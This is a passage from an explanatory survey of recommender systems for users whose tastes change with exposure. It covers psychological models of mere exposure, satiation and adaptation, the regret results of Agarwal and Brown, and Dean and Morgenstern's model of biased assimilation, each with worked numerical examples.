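Sguerra and colleagues nevertheless found an inverted U for music on the streaming service Deezer. They followed 125,000 users who had each come across at least one of 124 new songs 40 times in two months, and counted a song as listened to if the user stayed for 30 seconds. On their fitted curve, the chance of listening rises only from about 79% to 79.5% by the 12th exposure, then falls to 75% by the 40th. The sample consists mostly of fans, since anyone who tired of a song after five plays never reached 40. For classic rock albums, which most users probably knew already, the chance of listening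 only fell.

Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, wrote formulas for three psychological effects, including this one. They describe a user's tastes by a list of numbers *p*, one for each feature such as jazz or folk, and an item by a matching list *v*. The user's rating is the sum of the products of matching numbers, plus noise. Under mere exposure, each item shown moves the user's tastes a fixed fraction *α* of the way towards it:

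$$p_{t+1} = p_t + \alpha\,(v_t - p_t)$$

If a listener starts with a taste of 0.2 for jazz and 0.8 for folk, and *α* is 0.1, one pure jazz track, with values of 1 for jazz and 0 for folk, changes those tastes to 0.28 and 0.72. After ten such tracks in total, they are 0.72 and 0.28.

The researchers simulated users of this kind with several recommenders. When the recommender always picked the item it expected the user to rate highest, the user's tastes converged on one item, which it kept recommending. When it picked at random, tastes stayed near neutral. A softmax recommender, which uses the multinomial logit formula to favour high-scoring items, made users' tastes cycle.

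They then changed the softmax recommender so that it only showed items in the direction the user's tastes had just been moving. This raised both the average rating and the diversity of what users consumed. That would be impossible if tastes were fixed, because softmax provably gives the best trade-off between the two. So a designer who compares systems on engagement and diversity could end up choosing the one that changes users' tastes more.

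In this formula, learning to like jazz means giving up some folk. Sguerra, Tran and Hennequin (2023), in *Ex2Vec*, object that a person can like both the Beatles and the Rolling Stones, and that the formula has no inverted U. In their model, each song has its own distance from the user, and listening to a song shortens only that song's distance. Interest peaks at a middle distance. The effect of each listen also fades over time. With a common decay setting, a listen four days ago counts about half as much as one yesterday, and one 100 days ago about a tenth as much.

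### Better or worse than expected

Operant conditioning means learning from consequences, as when a rat presses a button more often because pressing it brings food. In the version by Curmei and colleagues, users compare each item with what they have come to expect, which is an average of their past ratings that can give recent ones more weight. A pleasant surprise moves their tastes towards the item and a disappointment moves them away:

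$$p_{t+1} = p_t + \alpha\,|z_t|\,\big(\operatorname{sign}(z_t)\,v_t - p_t\big), \qquad z_t = \arctan(\text{rating}_t - \text{expected rating}_t)$$

(The published formula has the subtraction the other way round, which would make people dislike pleasant surprises. The paper's explanation and simulations need the order given here.)

Suppose a listener's taste for jazz is 0.5, *α* is 0.1, and a jazz track earns a rating of 0.5. The taste rises to 0.51 if the listener expected 0.3, and falls to 0.47 if the listener expected 0.7. Both surprises are 0.2, but the disappointment changes the taste three times as much because it pulls the taste towards −1, which is 1.5 away, while 1 is only 0.5 away.

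In the simulations, this produced boom-and-bust cycles. A recommender that always picked its best guess found something the user liked, and the user's ratings rose. The user's expectations rose too, until nothing could exceed them, and then a slight disappointment started a decline. The recommender kept showing the same thing while the user lost interest in almost everything. Eventually expectations fell far enough for something else to pleasantly surprise the user, and the cycle began again. Curmei and colleagues know of no psychological evidence for such swings.

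The evidence for this formula is also the weakest of the three. In the closest study they found, people chose between two online shops, and many based their choice on differences in things like delivery cost, delivery time and price. This shows that people respond to incentives, which they would do even if their tastes were fixed.

### Returning to a baseline

Hedonic adaptation is the tendency to get used to good and bad things and drift back to a usual level of happiness. Its formula moves tastes towards a fixed baseline *p*\*:

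$$p_{t+1} = p_t + \alpha\,(p^* - p_t)$$

With a baseline of 0.3 and *α* at 0.1, a taste of 0.8 falls to 0.75 after one step and 0.47 after ten. The item shown doesn't appear in the formula, so the recommender has no influence. When Curmei and colleagues combined this effect with mere exposure, users' tastes still drifted, but not as far from the baseline.

Several of the cited studies measured how people got used to things they had enjoyed. Students' happiness with a sticker they had chosen fell by 4.5 points out of 100 over three days. Enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points between ten seconds and one minute into it. The formula also implies that the song would keep losing its appeal if someone switched it off, but a drop during one minute of listening could equally be boredom that lifts after a break.

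### Boredom that lifts with rest

Psychologists call that kind of boredom satiation. The review *Desire over Time* (Redden, 2015) defines it as a drop in enjoyment with repeated consumption, and notes that people usually recover. Recovery time varies a lot. People who ate the same macaroni and cheese once a week for five weeks didn't tire of it, but people who heard the chorus of their favourite song 20 times had barely recovered three weeks later. Presentation also affects satiation. People tired of an assortment of jellybeans more slowly when the labels named the flavours than when they just read "jellybean".

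Leqi, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2020), in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, give each option a satiation level *s*, which rises when the user consumes it and fades otherwise. Leaving out random noise, the model is

$$\text{rating}_t = b - \lambda s_t, \qquad s_{t+1} = \rho\,(s_t + u_t)$$

where *b* is the rating when fresh, *λ* is how much satiation hurts, *ρ* is the share of satiation that carries over to the next turn, and *u* is 1 if the user consumed the option this turn and 0 if not. In the terms used for bandits earlier, such an option is neither rested nor restless, because it changes both when the learner picks it and when the learner leaves it alone.

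A song with *b* = 3, *λ* = 3 and *ρ* = 0.5, played four times in a row, earns ratings of 3, 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375. If the service then skips it for one turn, the next rating is about 1.6, and if it skips two turns, about 2.3. A service that had only this song and kept playing it would end up with ratings close to 0. If it alternated between two such songs, each would settle at a rating of 2, and with five in rotation each would settle at 2.9. Leqi and colleagues proved that rotation is optimal when all the options have the same parameters and there is no noise, so in that case the service can choose optimally without knowing the parameters' values.

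When options differ, always picking the one the user would like most right now can lower the total rating over time. Suppose a service plays one song on each of three turns, choosing between two songs with fresh ratings of 1.75 and 1, with *λ* = 1 and *ρ* = 0.5. If it always picks the song with the higher current rating, it plays the better song twice, for 1.75 and 1.25, and gets 1 from either song on the last turn, for a total of 4. If it plays the weaker song on the second turn instead, the better song has time to recover, and the total is 1.75 + 1 + 1.5 = 4.25.

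Planning like this requires knowing the parameters, but the designer can't observe satiation directly. The paper's algorithm, Explore-Estimate-Plan, therefore starts by showing each option many times in a row. In the run above, the ratings fall short of the first one by 0, 1.5, 2.25 and 2.625. Each shortfall is half the previous one plus 1.5, so *ρ* is 0.5, *ρλ* is 1.5 and *λ* is 3. When satiation is noisy, the algorithm fits a straight line that predicts each shortfall from the previous one, and the error in the estimates shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n* for *n* repetitions.

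The learner's regret over *T* turns grows no faster than about *T*^(2/3), so its average regret per turn shrinks towards zero. Regret is measured against the best fixed plan for each short stretch of turns, starting from whatever satiation the learner has already caused. One drawback is that measuring how easily users get bored requires the service to bore them.

### The same evenings, opposite advice

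A designer who picks the wrong form can get exactly the wrong recommendation. Suppose a listener starts with a taste of 0.5 for both jazz and folk, and the service plays jazz three evenings running. Under mere exposure with *α* = 0.1, and under satiation with *ρ* = 0.5 and *λ* = 0.2, the ratings would be:

| | Mere exposure | Satiation |
|---|---|---|
| Jazz, first evening | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Jazz, second evening | 0.55 | 0.40 |
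| Jazz, third evening | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Jazz, if played on the fourth | 0.64 | 0.33 |
| Folk, if played on the fourth | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Better choice for the fourth | Jazz | Folk |

If the log records only that jazz was playing, it fits both columns. Ratings would settle the matter here, because they rise in one column and fall in the other. (With an inverted U, both could be right at different times, and the better choice would depend on whether the listener had passed the peak.)

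Ratings from consecutive plays don't help tell the two forms apart when both predict a decline. Suppose a user's liking for a song starts at 3 and adapts towards a baseline of 0, halving at every step. The ratings are 3, 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375, the same as those satiation produced above, and further plays in a row would match too. Explore-Estimate-Plan would fit its satiation model perfectly to this user, rest the song for two turns, and predict a rating of 2.3 on its return. The actual rating would be about 0.05, because the user's liking would keep halving during the rest.

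### Gaps, doses and pauses

To tell the forms apart, a designer needs to vary how often people see an option and how long they go without it. The formulas predict these effects on an option's next rating:

| Form | More exposures in the same time | A pause with nothing shown | A longer gap filled with other options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mere exposure | Rises | No change | Falls, as the others pull tastes away |
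| Operant conditioning | Depends on expectations | No change | Depends on how good the others are |
| Hedonic adaptation | No effect | Moves on towards the baseline | Moves on towards the baseline |
| Satiation | Falls | Recovers | Recovers |

Everyone in the comics experiment read ten comics from each series, so only the gaps between comics from the same series varied. Light readers gave higher ratings when the series rotated, as satiation predicts. Heavy readers tended to give higher ratings when each series was read in a block. Mere exposure predicts this because in a block each comic adds to the liking built up by the last, whereas in rotation it must first make up for liking lost during the four comics in between. Collecting ratings again a day later would have been a useful check, since the light readers' ratings in the block group should have recovered overnight if they were only sated.

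The simple formulas fit other experiments with gaps less well. In *When twice is better than once*, people liked items more the second time if other items came in between, but not if the repeat was immediate. The mere exposure formula predicts the opposite. This result could come from a mixture of growing familiarity and short-lived boredom, or from people noticing an immediate repeat and discounting its familiarity.

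In *Children's liking and wanting of snack products*, children ate the same snack every day for three weeks. Those who ate a large chocolate-hazelnut snack came to like it less, while liking for two small snacks, one sweet and one sweet-sour, stayed stable. The snacks differed in flavour as well as size, so this comparison alone doesn't isolate the effect of size.

A control group is needed to tell whether higher ratings after a pause are a lasting effect of mere exposure. In *Optimising Repeated Exposure*, children who tasted daikon, a white radish, once a week raised their average rating from 2.0 to 2.6, and six months later it was 2.8. The control group's average rose almost as much, from 2.0 to 2.5, and was 2.7 six months later. Perhaps the children's tastes were changing anyway, or the test sessions gave the control group enough exposure to raise its ratings.

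When people are asked for ratings can also affect the ratings they give. *Aesthetic Processing Differences Between Representational and Defamiliarized Photographic Images* points out that participants in studies of mere exposure usually give ratings after seeing everything, while participants in studies that find declining enjoyment tend to give them throughout. A music service may therefore see more boredom if it asks for a rating after every song than if it asks at the end of the week.

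Looking only at averages can lead to wrong conclusions, even from a well-designed experiment. *Identifying the temporal profiles of hedonic decline* distinguishes people whose enjoyment stays flat, declines steadily, or drops quickly. A music recommender that used a single satiation curve for all of them would withhold songs that some listeners never tire of and bring songs back too soon for others.

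## Choosing menus for a user whose taste depends on past choices

The formulas for mere exposure and satiation specify how taste responds to exposure, leaving only a few numbers to estimate. A designer who doesn't trust any single formula needs a method that works for many. In *Diversified Recommendations for Agents with Adaptive Preferences*, Agarwal and Brown (2022) studied how to make recommendations to a user whose tastes can depend on past choices in a wide range of unknown ways. They proved that a recommender can earn almost as much reward as the best strategy in a restricted set, but that no algorithm can do this against some more demanding benchmarks.

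### Shares of past choices

In each round, the recommender shows the user a menu of *k* items from a catalogue of *n*, and the user picks one. A memory vector *v* records the share of the user's past choices that went to each item, so someone who has picked five thrillers, three comedies and two documentaries has the memory (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). Each item *i* has a score function *f*, unknown to the designer, that turns this whole vector into a score between 0 and 1.

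The user chooses from the menu according to a multinomial logit model whose weights are the scores, which change with the user's memory. For example, watching more thrillers can make them more or less attractive to the user, and their appeal can also depend on how many comedies the user has watched.

Each choice gives the recommender a reward, such as advertising revenue. Rewards may change from round to round in any pattern, and the recommender learns only the reward of the item the user picked. The reward doesn't include the user's enjoyment unless the designer adds it.

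The memory vector leaves out titles that the user saw but didn't pick, even if they appeared on fifty menus. It also leaves out how many choices the user has made, so a user who has chosen jazz once and folk once has the same memory as one who has chosen each a hundred times, although the first user is probably still finding out about both.

Menu choices also reveal only relative scores, since scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 produce the same choices as 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. Dano and colleagues note the equivalent in their model, where if last week's choice raises the utility of every option by the same amount, the effect cancels out. We couldn't tell from the log, for example, whether a good film had made someone keener on films in general.

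### Which targets the recommender can reach

The recommender controls which menus the user sees and how often, but not which item the user picks. Agarwal and Brown use the term instantaneously realisable distributions, or IRD, for the choice distributions it can produce this way given the user's current memory of past choices. For instance, if each menu holds two items and all scores are equal, no item can get more than half of the choices, even if it appears in every menu.

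A follow-up by Agarwal and Brown (2024), *Online Recommendations for Agents with Discounted Adaptive Preferences*, gives a simple test for whether a target belongs to this set. If the designer wants item *i* to get a share *x* of the choices, the item's menu time is

$$\mu_i = \frac{k \, x_i / f_i(v)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} x_j / f_j(v)}$$

The scores *f* are those at memory *v*, and the target is achievable there exactly when no item's menu time exceeds 1.

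Suppose a thriller, a comedy and a documentary have scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, each menu shows two of them, and the target is for each to be chosen a third of the time. Dividing each third by the score gives 0.37, 0.56 and 1.11. Scaled to total 2, because each menu has two films, these values mean that the films would have to be on about 36%, 55% and 109% of the menus. The target is therefore impossible, since no film can be on more than 100% of them. The documentary wins a third of the choices against the comedy and only a quarter against the thriller, so it can reach a third overall only if the thriller never appears, and then the thriller would miss its own target.

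If the documentary's score rises to 0.4, the menu times become 0.42, 0.63 and 0.95, and the recommender can reach the target. It can do so by showing the thriller with the comedy 7% of the time, the thriller with the documentary 42% of the time, and the comedy with the documentary 51% of the time.

To see why the test works, we can give each menu a weight equal to how often it appears divided by the total score of its items. The chance that the user picks an item is then the item's score times the combined weight of the menus that contain it. An item's menu time is the fraction of the total weight that belongs to those menus, so it cannot exceed 1. Conversely, when every menu time is at most 1, a greedy procedure finds suitable menus in at most *n* stages by repeatedly using the *k* items with the most menu time left. The 2022 method had to list every possible menu, and a catalogue of 100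 items has about 75 million menus of five.

The set of achievable targets changes with memory because the scores do. Suppose the documentary's score is 0.3 plus 0.4 times its share of past choices, while the other two scores stay fixed. The documentary's menu time falls to 1 when its score reaches 0.36, at a share of 15%. Below that share, no menus will split the user's next choice evenly, so the even split isn't achievable at every possible memory. Agarwal and Brown call the targets that are achievable at every possible memory EIRD, for everywhere instantaneously realisable distributions.

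EIRD can be empty if some scores get too low, so every score is assumed to be at least some positive number *λ*, an assumption called dispersion. In the 2022 paper, a *λ* of *k*²/*n* guarantees that EIRD contains the even split and a small region around it. The menu-time test lowers the requirement to *k*/*n*. With 10,000 titles and menus of 20, this reduces the minimum score from 0.04 to 0.002.

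A higher floor makes less even targets achievable. With 10,000 titles, menus of five and a floor of 0.05, the 2022 result implies that an even spread over any 500 titles is in EIRD, and the menu-time test shows that the same is true for any 100 titles. Agarwal and Brown used results of this kind to prove that, with a high enough floor, EIRD contains a distribution close to every sufficiently diverse one. They measure diversity by entropy, which is highest when all items get equal shares.

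### Why the best fixed menus are an impossible benchmark

One natural benchmark for regret is the best fixed probability distribution over menus, used in every round. Agarwal and Brown proved that for every algorithm there is a case where regret against this benchmark grows in proportion to the number of rounds, even if the designer knows the score functions exactly.

Their proof relies on a trap, illustrated here with invented numbers. A thriller's score is 0.05 plus 0.9 times the thriller share of past choices, and a documentary's score uses the same formula with the documentary share. A comedy's score is 0.05 plus 0.9 times the share of everything except thrillers. For the first 1,000 rounds, thrillers and comedies each give a reward of 1 and documentaries give 0. In the next 500 rounds, either all rewards are 0, or documentaries give 10 and comedies give -10.

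If nothing earns a reward in the second phase, the best fixed menu is the thriller and the comedy, which earns 1,000. If documentaries earn a reward in the second phase, a menu of the thriller and the documentary is much better. The user picks each half the time on average, so this menu earns 500 in the first phase and 2,500 in the second.

The recommender has to commit before it knows which case it is in. Suppose it shows the thriller and the comedy for 1,000 rounds. Thrillers then make up about half of the user's memory and documentaries none of it, so a documentary shown next to a thriller has a 9% chance of being chosen. By round 1,500 that chance has only risen to about 12%, and documentaries have brought in a reward of about 525 instead of 2,500. If the recommender instead gets the user used to documentaries and they never bring in any reward, it has given up 500. Making both phases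 ten times as long makes the losses ten times as large.

Agarwal and Brown also ruled out comparison with the best choice distribution achievable at an even memory, for a similar reason: following the early rewards can make that distribution unachievable.

They therefore measure regret against the best distribution in EIRD that meets a minimum level of diversity set by the designer. The recommender can always reach such a target, whatever it did earlier. But the benchmark is modest because EIRD may contain little beyond nearly even spreads. If only one of 1,000 titles yields a reward, an even spread collects it once in 1,000 rounds.

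### Steer, measure, extrapolate

The 2022 algorithm learns the score functions before using them. It learns them at memories close to the even split, because the recommender can reach those from any starting memory. To even out a user's memory, it keeps showing the *k* items the user has picked least. To move to a nearby test point, it keeps showing the *k* items whose counts are furthest below their targets.

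At each test point, it measures relative scores by putting the same item on every menu and comparing the other items with it. If the user chooses the thriller over the comedy 60 to 40 and over the documentary 75 to 25, the three scores are in the ratio 3 to 2 to 1. It then fits functions to the scores from all the test points and uses them to extrapolate to memories the user has never had.

Measuring disturbs what the recommender is measuring, since every test choice enters the memory. This largely explains how long learning takes. Estimating scores to within an error *ε* takes about 1/*ε*² choices. If those choices are to shift the memory by no more than *ε*, the user must already have made about 1/*ε*³ choices. In the worst case the recommender earns nothing during that time, and afterwards it loses about *ε* per round because its scores are slightly off. Over *T* rounds the two losses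 balance when

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon^3} = \varepsilon T, \quad \text{so} \quad \varepsilon = T^{-1/4} \quad \text{and the total loss is of order } T^{3/4}.$$

In the remaining rounds the algorithm searches for the distribution of choices with the highest reward. It picks a target, varies it slightly at random to find out which direction increases the reward, and uses the learned scores to work out the menus. It allows any sufficiently diverse target that was achievable at all the memories the user has had since the search began, because computing EIRD itself would mean checking infinitely many memories. This set of allowed targets shrinks over time but, apart from small errors in the scores, never loses a target in EIRD. The search also adds regret of order *T*^(3/4), so the total regret is of that order, up to logarithmic factors.

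The average loss per round therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/*T*^(1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many choices. If we ignore constants, which grow with the catalogue, the average loss after 10,000 choices is about a tenth of the maximum reward. A heavy user of a music service might make 10,000 choices within a year, but someone who watches one film every evening would need 27 years.

Regret can be much lower when the designer knows more. In *Online Stackelberg Optimization via Nonlinear Control*, Brown, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden (2024) treated recommendation as controlling a system whose rules the designer knows. They assumed that choices match their probabilities exactly and that the designer learns after each round what reward every item would have given. Regret against EIRD then falls to order √*T*, which after 10,000 rounds is about 100 instead of 1,000, again ignoring constants.

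### Tastes that reveal themselves near the even split

Extrapolation works only if the score functions' values in a small region determine their values everywhere. Agarwal and Brown call a class of functions locally learnable if accurate enough measurements around a single memory, however small the region, are enough to predict the scores at all memories.

Polynomials of limited degree qualify when each item's score depends only on that item's own share. Polynomials in all the shares also qualify, as long as they are linear in each share or the scores always add up to the same total. These can describe a rabbit hole, where a group of items reinforce one another and make the user like everything else less. Sums of a few waves, which suit users who go through phases, qualify with a slightly weaker guarantee because the region can't be too small.

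The measurements have to be very precise. Suppose the documentary's score is a linear function of its share, and the recommender measures it at shares of 30% and 36% with errors of 0.01 in opposite directions. The estimated slope is off by 0.33, so the predicted score at a share of 100% is off by about 0.22. Errors grow further if the function is a curve. The number of test points can also become too large. For polynomials of degree *d* in all the shares, it grows like *n*^*d*, so 1,000 items and degree 2 require roughly a million test points, each with its own round of steering.

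Functions with sudden bends don't qualify, and neither do neural networks built from piecewise-linear units. Suppose a user's interest in documentaries stays flat until they make up half of past choices, then rises sharply. Measurements near the even split would never detect this tipping point, which a designer worried about rabbit holes would particularly want to know about.

Testing a mix of choices far from the user's current one is slow, because early choices never leave the memory. If 60 of a user's first 100 choices were documentaries, the user has to pick 200 other items before the share falls to 20%. The next large move starts from 300 choices and takes longer. Agarwal and Brown proved that each move multiplies the length of the history by at least 1 + *δ*, where *δ* is the largest drop in any item's share. Visiting 51 test points, with a drop of 0.4 at each of the 50 moves between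 them, therefore takes at least 1.4^50, or about 20 million, rounds. The bound holds even if the recommender can force the user's choices and read the scores directly.

### When old choices fade

Tastes probably depend more on last month's choices than on those of ten years ago. In the follow-up, Agarwal and Brown multiply the weight of every past choice by a discount factor *γ* each time the user chooses again. With *γ* = 0.99, a choice made 69 rounds ago counts half as much as the latest, and the memory effectively spans 1/(1 − *γ*) = 100 choices.

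They also replace local learnability with weaker or different conditions. Preferences are smooth if every score stays above a floor and a small change in memory can only cause a proportionally small change in score. They are scale-bounded if each score stays within a factor *σ* of a line that rises with the item's share of memory:

$$\frac{(1-\lambda)v_i + \lambda}{\sigma} \;\le\; f_i(v) \;\le\; \sigma\big((1-\lambda)v_i + \lambda\big)$$

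With *λ* = 0.01 and *σ* = 1.2, an item that makes up 40% of memory must score between 0.34 and 0.49. The table gives the order of regret over *T* rounds, leaving out logarithmic factors and the effect of catalogue size.

| Span of memory | Preferences | Benchmark | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| About *T*^*c* choices, *c* up to 1 | Smooth | EIRD | *T*^(1−*c*/4) |
| About *T*^*c* choices, *c* below 1 | Smooth and scale-bounded | Nearly any distribution | *T*^(1−*c*/2) + *T*^(1/2+*c*/2) |
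| Fixed number of choices | Scale-bounded, with rewards that rarely change | Nearly any distribution | *T*^(5/6) |
| Fixed number of choices | Smooth only | EIRD | Can grow in proportion to *T* for a very long time |

In the first row, the recommender now measures scores at the user's current memory instead of extrapolating. It uses those scores while they remain accurate and measures again once the memory has moved. When all choices count equally (*c* = 1), this matches the 2022 paper's *T*^(3/4) rate for any smooth preferences. A tipping point is now an obstacle only if the score jumps.

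Scale-bounded preferences let the recommender aim for much more lopsided targets, because it can replace old habits in the memory with new ones. The benchmark then consists of every distribution blended with a fraction *φ* = 4*kλσ*² of the even split. With menus of two and the numbers above, *φ* is about 0.12, so the benchmark includes a distribution where the user picks the most profitable item at least 88% of the time. Regret is lowest when the memory spans about √*T* choices, because a shorter memory changes too much to measure accurately and a longer one takes too long to steer.

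This result is far from practical. It requires *λ* to be at least *T*^(−*c*/4) times a factor that grows with the catalogue. Even without that factor, the result needs at least 10^16 rounds when *λ* = 0.01 and *c* = 1/2. Scale-bounded preferences also poorly describe users who tire of what they choose often, as many people in the studies of repeated exposure did.

When the user's memory is short, the algorithm tests items one at a time. It keeps one item on every menu for a long stretch and fills the other slots with the items the user has picked least recently. That item comes to dominate the user's choices, and the algorithm records the resulting reward. It then repeats the process with other items to find which one yields the highest reward.

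The theorem does not penalize this, because the reward is the recommender's. If the designer sets the reward to advertising revenue, the algorithm will steer the user toward whichever taste advertisers pay most for. Low regret then means that the algorithm did this efficiently, and the user may be better or worse off.

### What remains out of reach

Without the link between share and score, the taste of a user with a short memory can be practically impossible to learn. If *γ* is below 1/2, the latest choice outweighs all earlier ones combined, so the exact order of recent choices is determined by the memory vector. With *γ* = 1/4 and 1,024 items, taste can depend on the last five choices, which have about 10^15 possible sequences.

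Agarwal and Brown constructed users whose tastes after one sequence of choices are unrelated to their tastes after any other. The best menus would produce an even spread of choices, which is in EIRD, but the recommender has to discover those menus separately for every sequence. Its regret therefore grows in proportion to the number of rounds, *T*, until *T* reaches roughly *n*^(log *n*). These users technically count as smooth, but only because the definition allows more steepness as the catalogue grows.

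They also looked for a better benchmark than EIRD that needs no special assumptions. An obvious candidate is the best self-sustaining mix of choices, meaning one that some menus can maintain once the user's memory matches it. They proved that even approximating the reward of this mix is NP-hard, so an efficient method for all cases is very unlikely.

The proof encodes a well-known problem in a user's preferences: finding the largest group of points in a network with no two linked. Each point becomes an item, and only one further item gives a reward. That item's score rises with the number of other items that hold at least 1/*n* of the memory, but drops sharply if any two of those are linked. Anyone who could find the best self-sustaining mix could therefore also find a good solution to the network problem. The difficulty is purely computational, because the designer in this case knows everything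 about the user and the rewards never change. Many actual users may be easier to choose menus for, since real tastes are unlikely to encode such a network and the score in the proof jumps abruptly at 1/*n*.

### Do diverse menus make learning easier?

Agarwal and Brown present their 2022 results as a practical argument for diversity. A recommender that avoids concentrating on a few items keeps users from forming habits that are hard to reverse, which makes low regret possible. The argument is sound when every past choice counts forever. When past choices are split almost evenly among items, the recommender can still move the user's memory in any direction, but once the user has chosen thousands of thrillers, moving it takes thousands of rounds.

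But the guarantee only compares the recommender with other diverse strategies. Low regret is achievable partly because the designer has excluded the strongest strategies from the comparison. If only one of 1,000 titles yields any reward, a service that built up a strong taste for that title could earn far more than one that kept to a nearly even spread of titles. The trap with thrillers and documentaries shows that no algorithm can always guess in advance which habits will be profitable. That is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that diversity is more profitable.

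The argument for diversity is also weaker when old choices lose their influence on the user's taste over time. For scale-bounded preferences, the 2024 algorithms lead users into concentrated habits and back out, and still achieve low regret. Diversity can also make menus worse for the user during the learning stage, when someone who only likes thrillers keeps getting menus of whatever they have picked least.

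In *Recycling History*, Sankagiri and colleagues (2025) give a different reason for diversity. After the user consumes a recommended item, the recommender asks them to compare it with an item from their history. These comparisons are informative if the history is varied enough, and a short phase of random recommendations is very likely to make it so. Regret is then of order √*T*. Models of this type usually assume fixed tastes, so variety helps by allowing better questions rather than by reversing habits.

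Low regret also doesn't prove that a designer has learned what the user likes. The short-memory algorithm for scale-bounded users, for example, achieves low regret without ever estimating a score function. *PREFER* (2026) presents a system that learns online how to personalise summaries of reviews, and gives a regret bound that allows for changing preferences. The paper notes that this bound doesn't establish how closely the learned preferences track the true ones, and tests that separately.

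### A state the designer can compute

Agarwal and Brown assume that the designer doesn't know the score functions but does know the rule that turns past choices into a memory vector, including the discount factor *γ*. The designer can then calculate the user's memory vector exactly from the log of choices. Suppose a user chose jazz once and then folk twice. If all choices count equally, jazz makes up 33% of the memory, but with *γ* = 0.5 it makes up 14%. A designer who used the wrong *γ* would match every measured score to the wrong memory vector. Agarwal and Brown note that their algorithm for smooth preferences can work with only a lower bound on *γ*, by checking how far the memory would have moved under every value the bound allows.

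Knowing the state rules out several other explanations. Each user has their own score functions, so lasting differences between people can't be mistaken for effects of past choices. The recommender also moves the memory deliberately, much as the coin flip assigned new users a week of jazz or folk. If the score functions stay fixed, any difference between the scores at two test points must come from moving the memory.

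That condition can easily fail, for example when a friend's recommendation of documentaries changes the score functions, or when the user watches films elsewhere that never reach the log. Brown and colleagues allow for outside shocks in their general framework, and show that regret grows with the total size of the shocks as long as no single one is too large. But in that framework the designer observes the state after each shock, which is impossible if the state is a set of tastes that can't be worked out from past choices.

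## Recovering a hidden preference vector from ratings

Agarwal and Brown's designer can calculate the user's state from the log of past choices. A designer who doesn't know how past choices determine the user's tastes has to infer those tastes from the user's responses, and each item shown to get a response may change them again. Engineers face a similar problem in electronics, where connecting a meter can alter the circuit. System identification is the engineering term for working out a system's rules from its inputs and outputs, which in a recommender are the items shown and the user's ratings.

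### Liked items attract, disliked items repel

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, studied a case where the designer knows how items change taste. As in the formulas by Curmei and colleagues, the user's taste *p* and the item *q* are lists of numbers, and the rating is the sum of their products, known as the inner product. Dean and Morgenstern scale every list to length 1, so ratings run from −1 to 1. Each item then moves the taste:

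$$\tilde{p}_{t+1} = p_t + \eta\,(p_t^\top q_t)\,q_t, \qquad p_{t+1} = \frac{\tilde{p}_{t+1}}{\lVert \tilde{p}_{t+1} \rVert}$$

The term in brackets is the rating, and the step size *η* sets how impressionable the user is. The second equation scales the result back to length 1.

Suppose the first number runs from folk (−1) to jazz (1), and the second from sung (−1) to instrumental (1). A listener with the taste (0.8, 0.6) hears the jazz record (1, 0) and rates it 0.8. With a step size of 0.5, hearing the record adds 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to the first number of the taste. That gives (1.2, 0.6), which scales back to length 1 as about (0.89, 0.45).

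If the service plays the folk record (−1, 0) instead, the rating is −0.8 and the listener's taste moves away from folk. The two minus signs cancel, so the disliked folk record strengthens the taste for jazz exactly as much as a liked jazz record does, and the taste again ends up at (0.89, 0.45).

Psychologists call this biased assimilation. People move towards content they already agree with and away from content they don't. Dean and Morgenstern took the formula from a 2019 model of how opinions polarise. Under the mere exposure formula, the folk record would instead have moved the listener towards folk. Their paper derives the consequences of biased assimilation but doesn't test it on people. Delplanque and colleagues found that repetition had no effect on how people rated unpleasant smells, which fits neither formula.

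### Steering is easy

If the service keeps playing the same jazz record, each play multiplies the jazz part of the listener's taste by 1.5 and leaves the rest unchanged, and then the whole taste vector is rescaled. The listener's ratings climb from 0.80 to 0.89, 0.95 and 0.98, and the eighth rating is above 0.999. Dean and Morgenstern measure regret against a perfect rating of 1 in every round, so the total regret is about 0.40, however long the service runs.

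Even a poor choice of record leads to little regret. If the listener barely likes a record at first and rates it 0.1, the twelfth rating is 0.99, and the total regret is about 4.7. So a designer who only wants high ratings doesn't need to find the user's favourite, because any item the user likes at all will become a favourite if the service plays it often enough.

The designer needs to know whether the user likes or dislikes the item. Dean and Morgenstern's test uses two items that point in roughly opposite directions, one liked and one disliked. The service picks one at random, shows it repeatedly and adds up the ratings. If the total is negative, it switches permanently to the other item. With rating noise of 0.5, inner products of at least 0.3 and a horizon of 10,000 rounds, the test takes 26 showings. Starting with the disliked item does no lasting harm, because showing it pushes the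 user's preferences towards the other item. The expected regret grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds.

High ratings are therefore poor evidence that a recommender has learned someone's taste. Users who start with quite different tastes can end up at the same item, an effect Dean and Morgenstern call mode collapse. In polarisation, by contrast, a whole population is shown the same item and splits into two camps, for and against it. Personalised items can produce as many camps as items in the catalogue, but the variety within each camp disappears.

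### Holding a taste in place takes a mixture

Because maximising ratings is easy, Dean and Morgenstern also considered a designer who wants to leave the user's taste unchanged. They score each round by the inner product of the current taste and the starting taste, which is 1 if nothing has changed. Always showing the item closest to the starting taste still changes the taste, unless the item matches it exactly. In the example, the jazz record moves the listener's taste all the way to (1, 0), where the score is 0.8, which is 0.2 below the maximum in every later round.

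A mixture of items can do better. Suppose the catalogue also has a mostly instrumental record at (0.28, 0.96), which the listener would rate 0.8 as well. If the service picks either record with equal probability, the average pull is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.8)\,(1,\,0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.8)\,(0.28,\,0.96) = 0.64\,(0.8,\,0.6)$$

This points in exactly the direction of the listener's taste, so on average it changes nothing after rescaling.

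The balance is stable only if the records are close enough to the listener's taste. For two records placed symmetrically like these, each must have a rating above 0.71, the cosine of 45 degrees. If the records are further apart, the taste can still balance in theory, but playing one record several times in a row by chance shifts it off balance, and biased assimilation then moves it further away. For larger catalogues, Dean and Morgenstern give an efficient algorithm for checking whether a suitable mixture exists.

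The paper's guarantee for such mixtures also assumes that each new item affects the user less than the last. If users stay equally impressionable, each item keeps shifting their taste, which never quite settles. Under the paper's conditions, the total loss of stability is, with high probability, at most the logarithm of the number of rounds.

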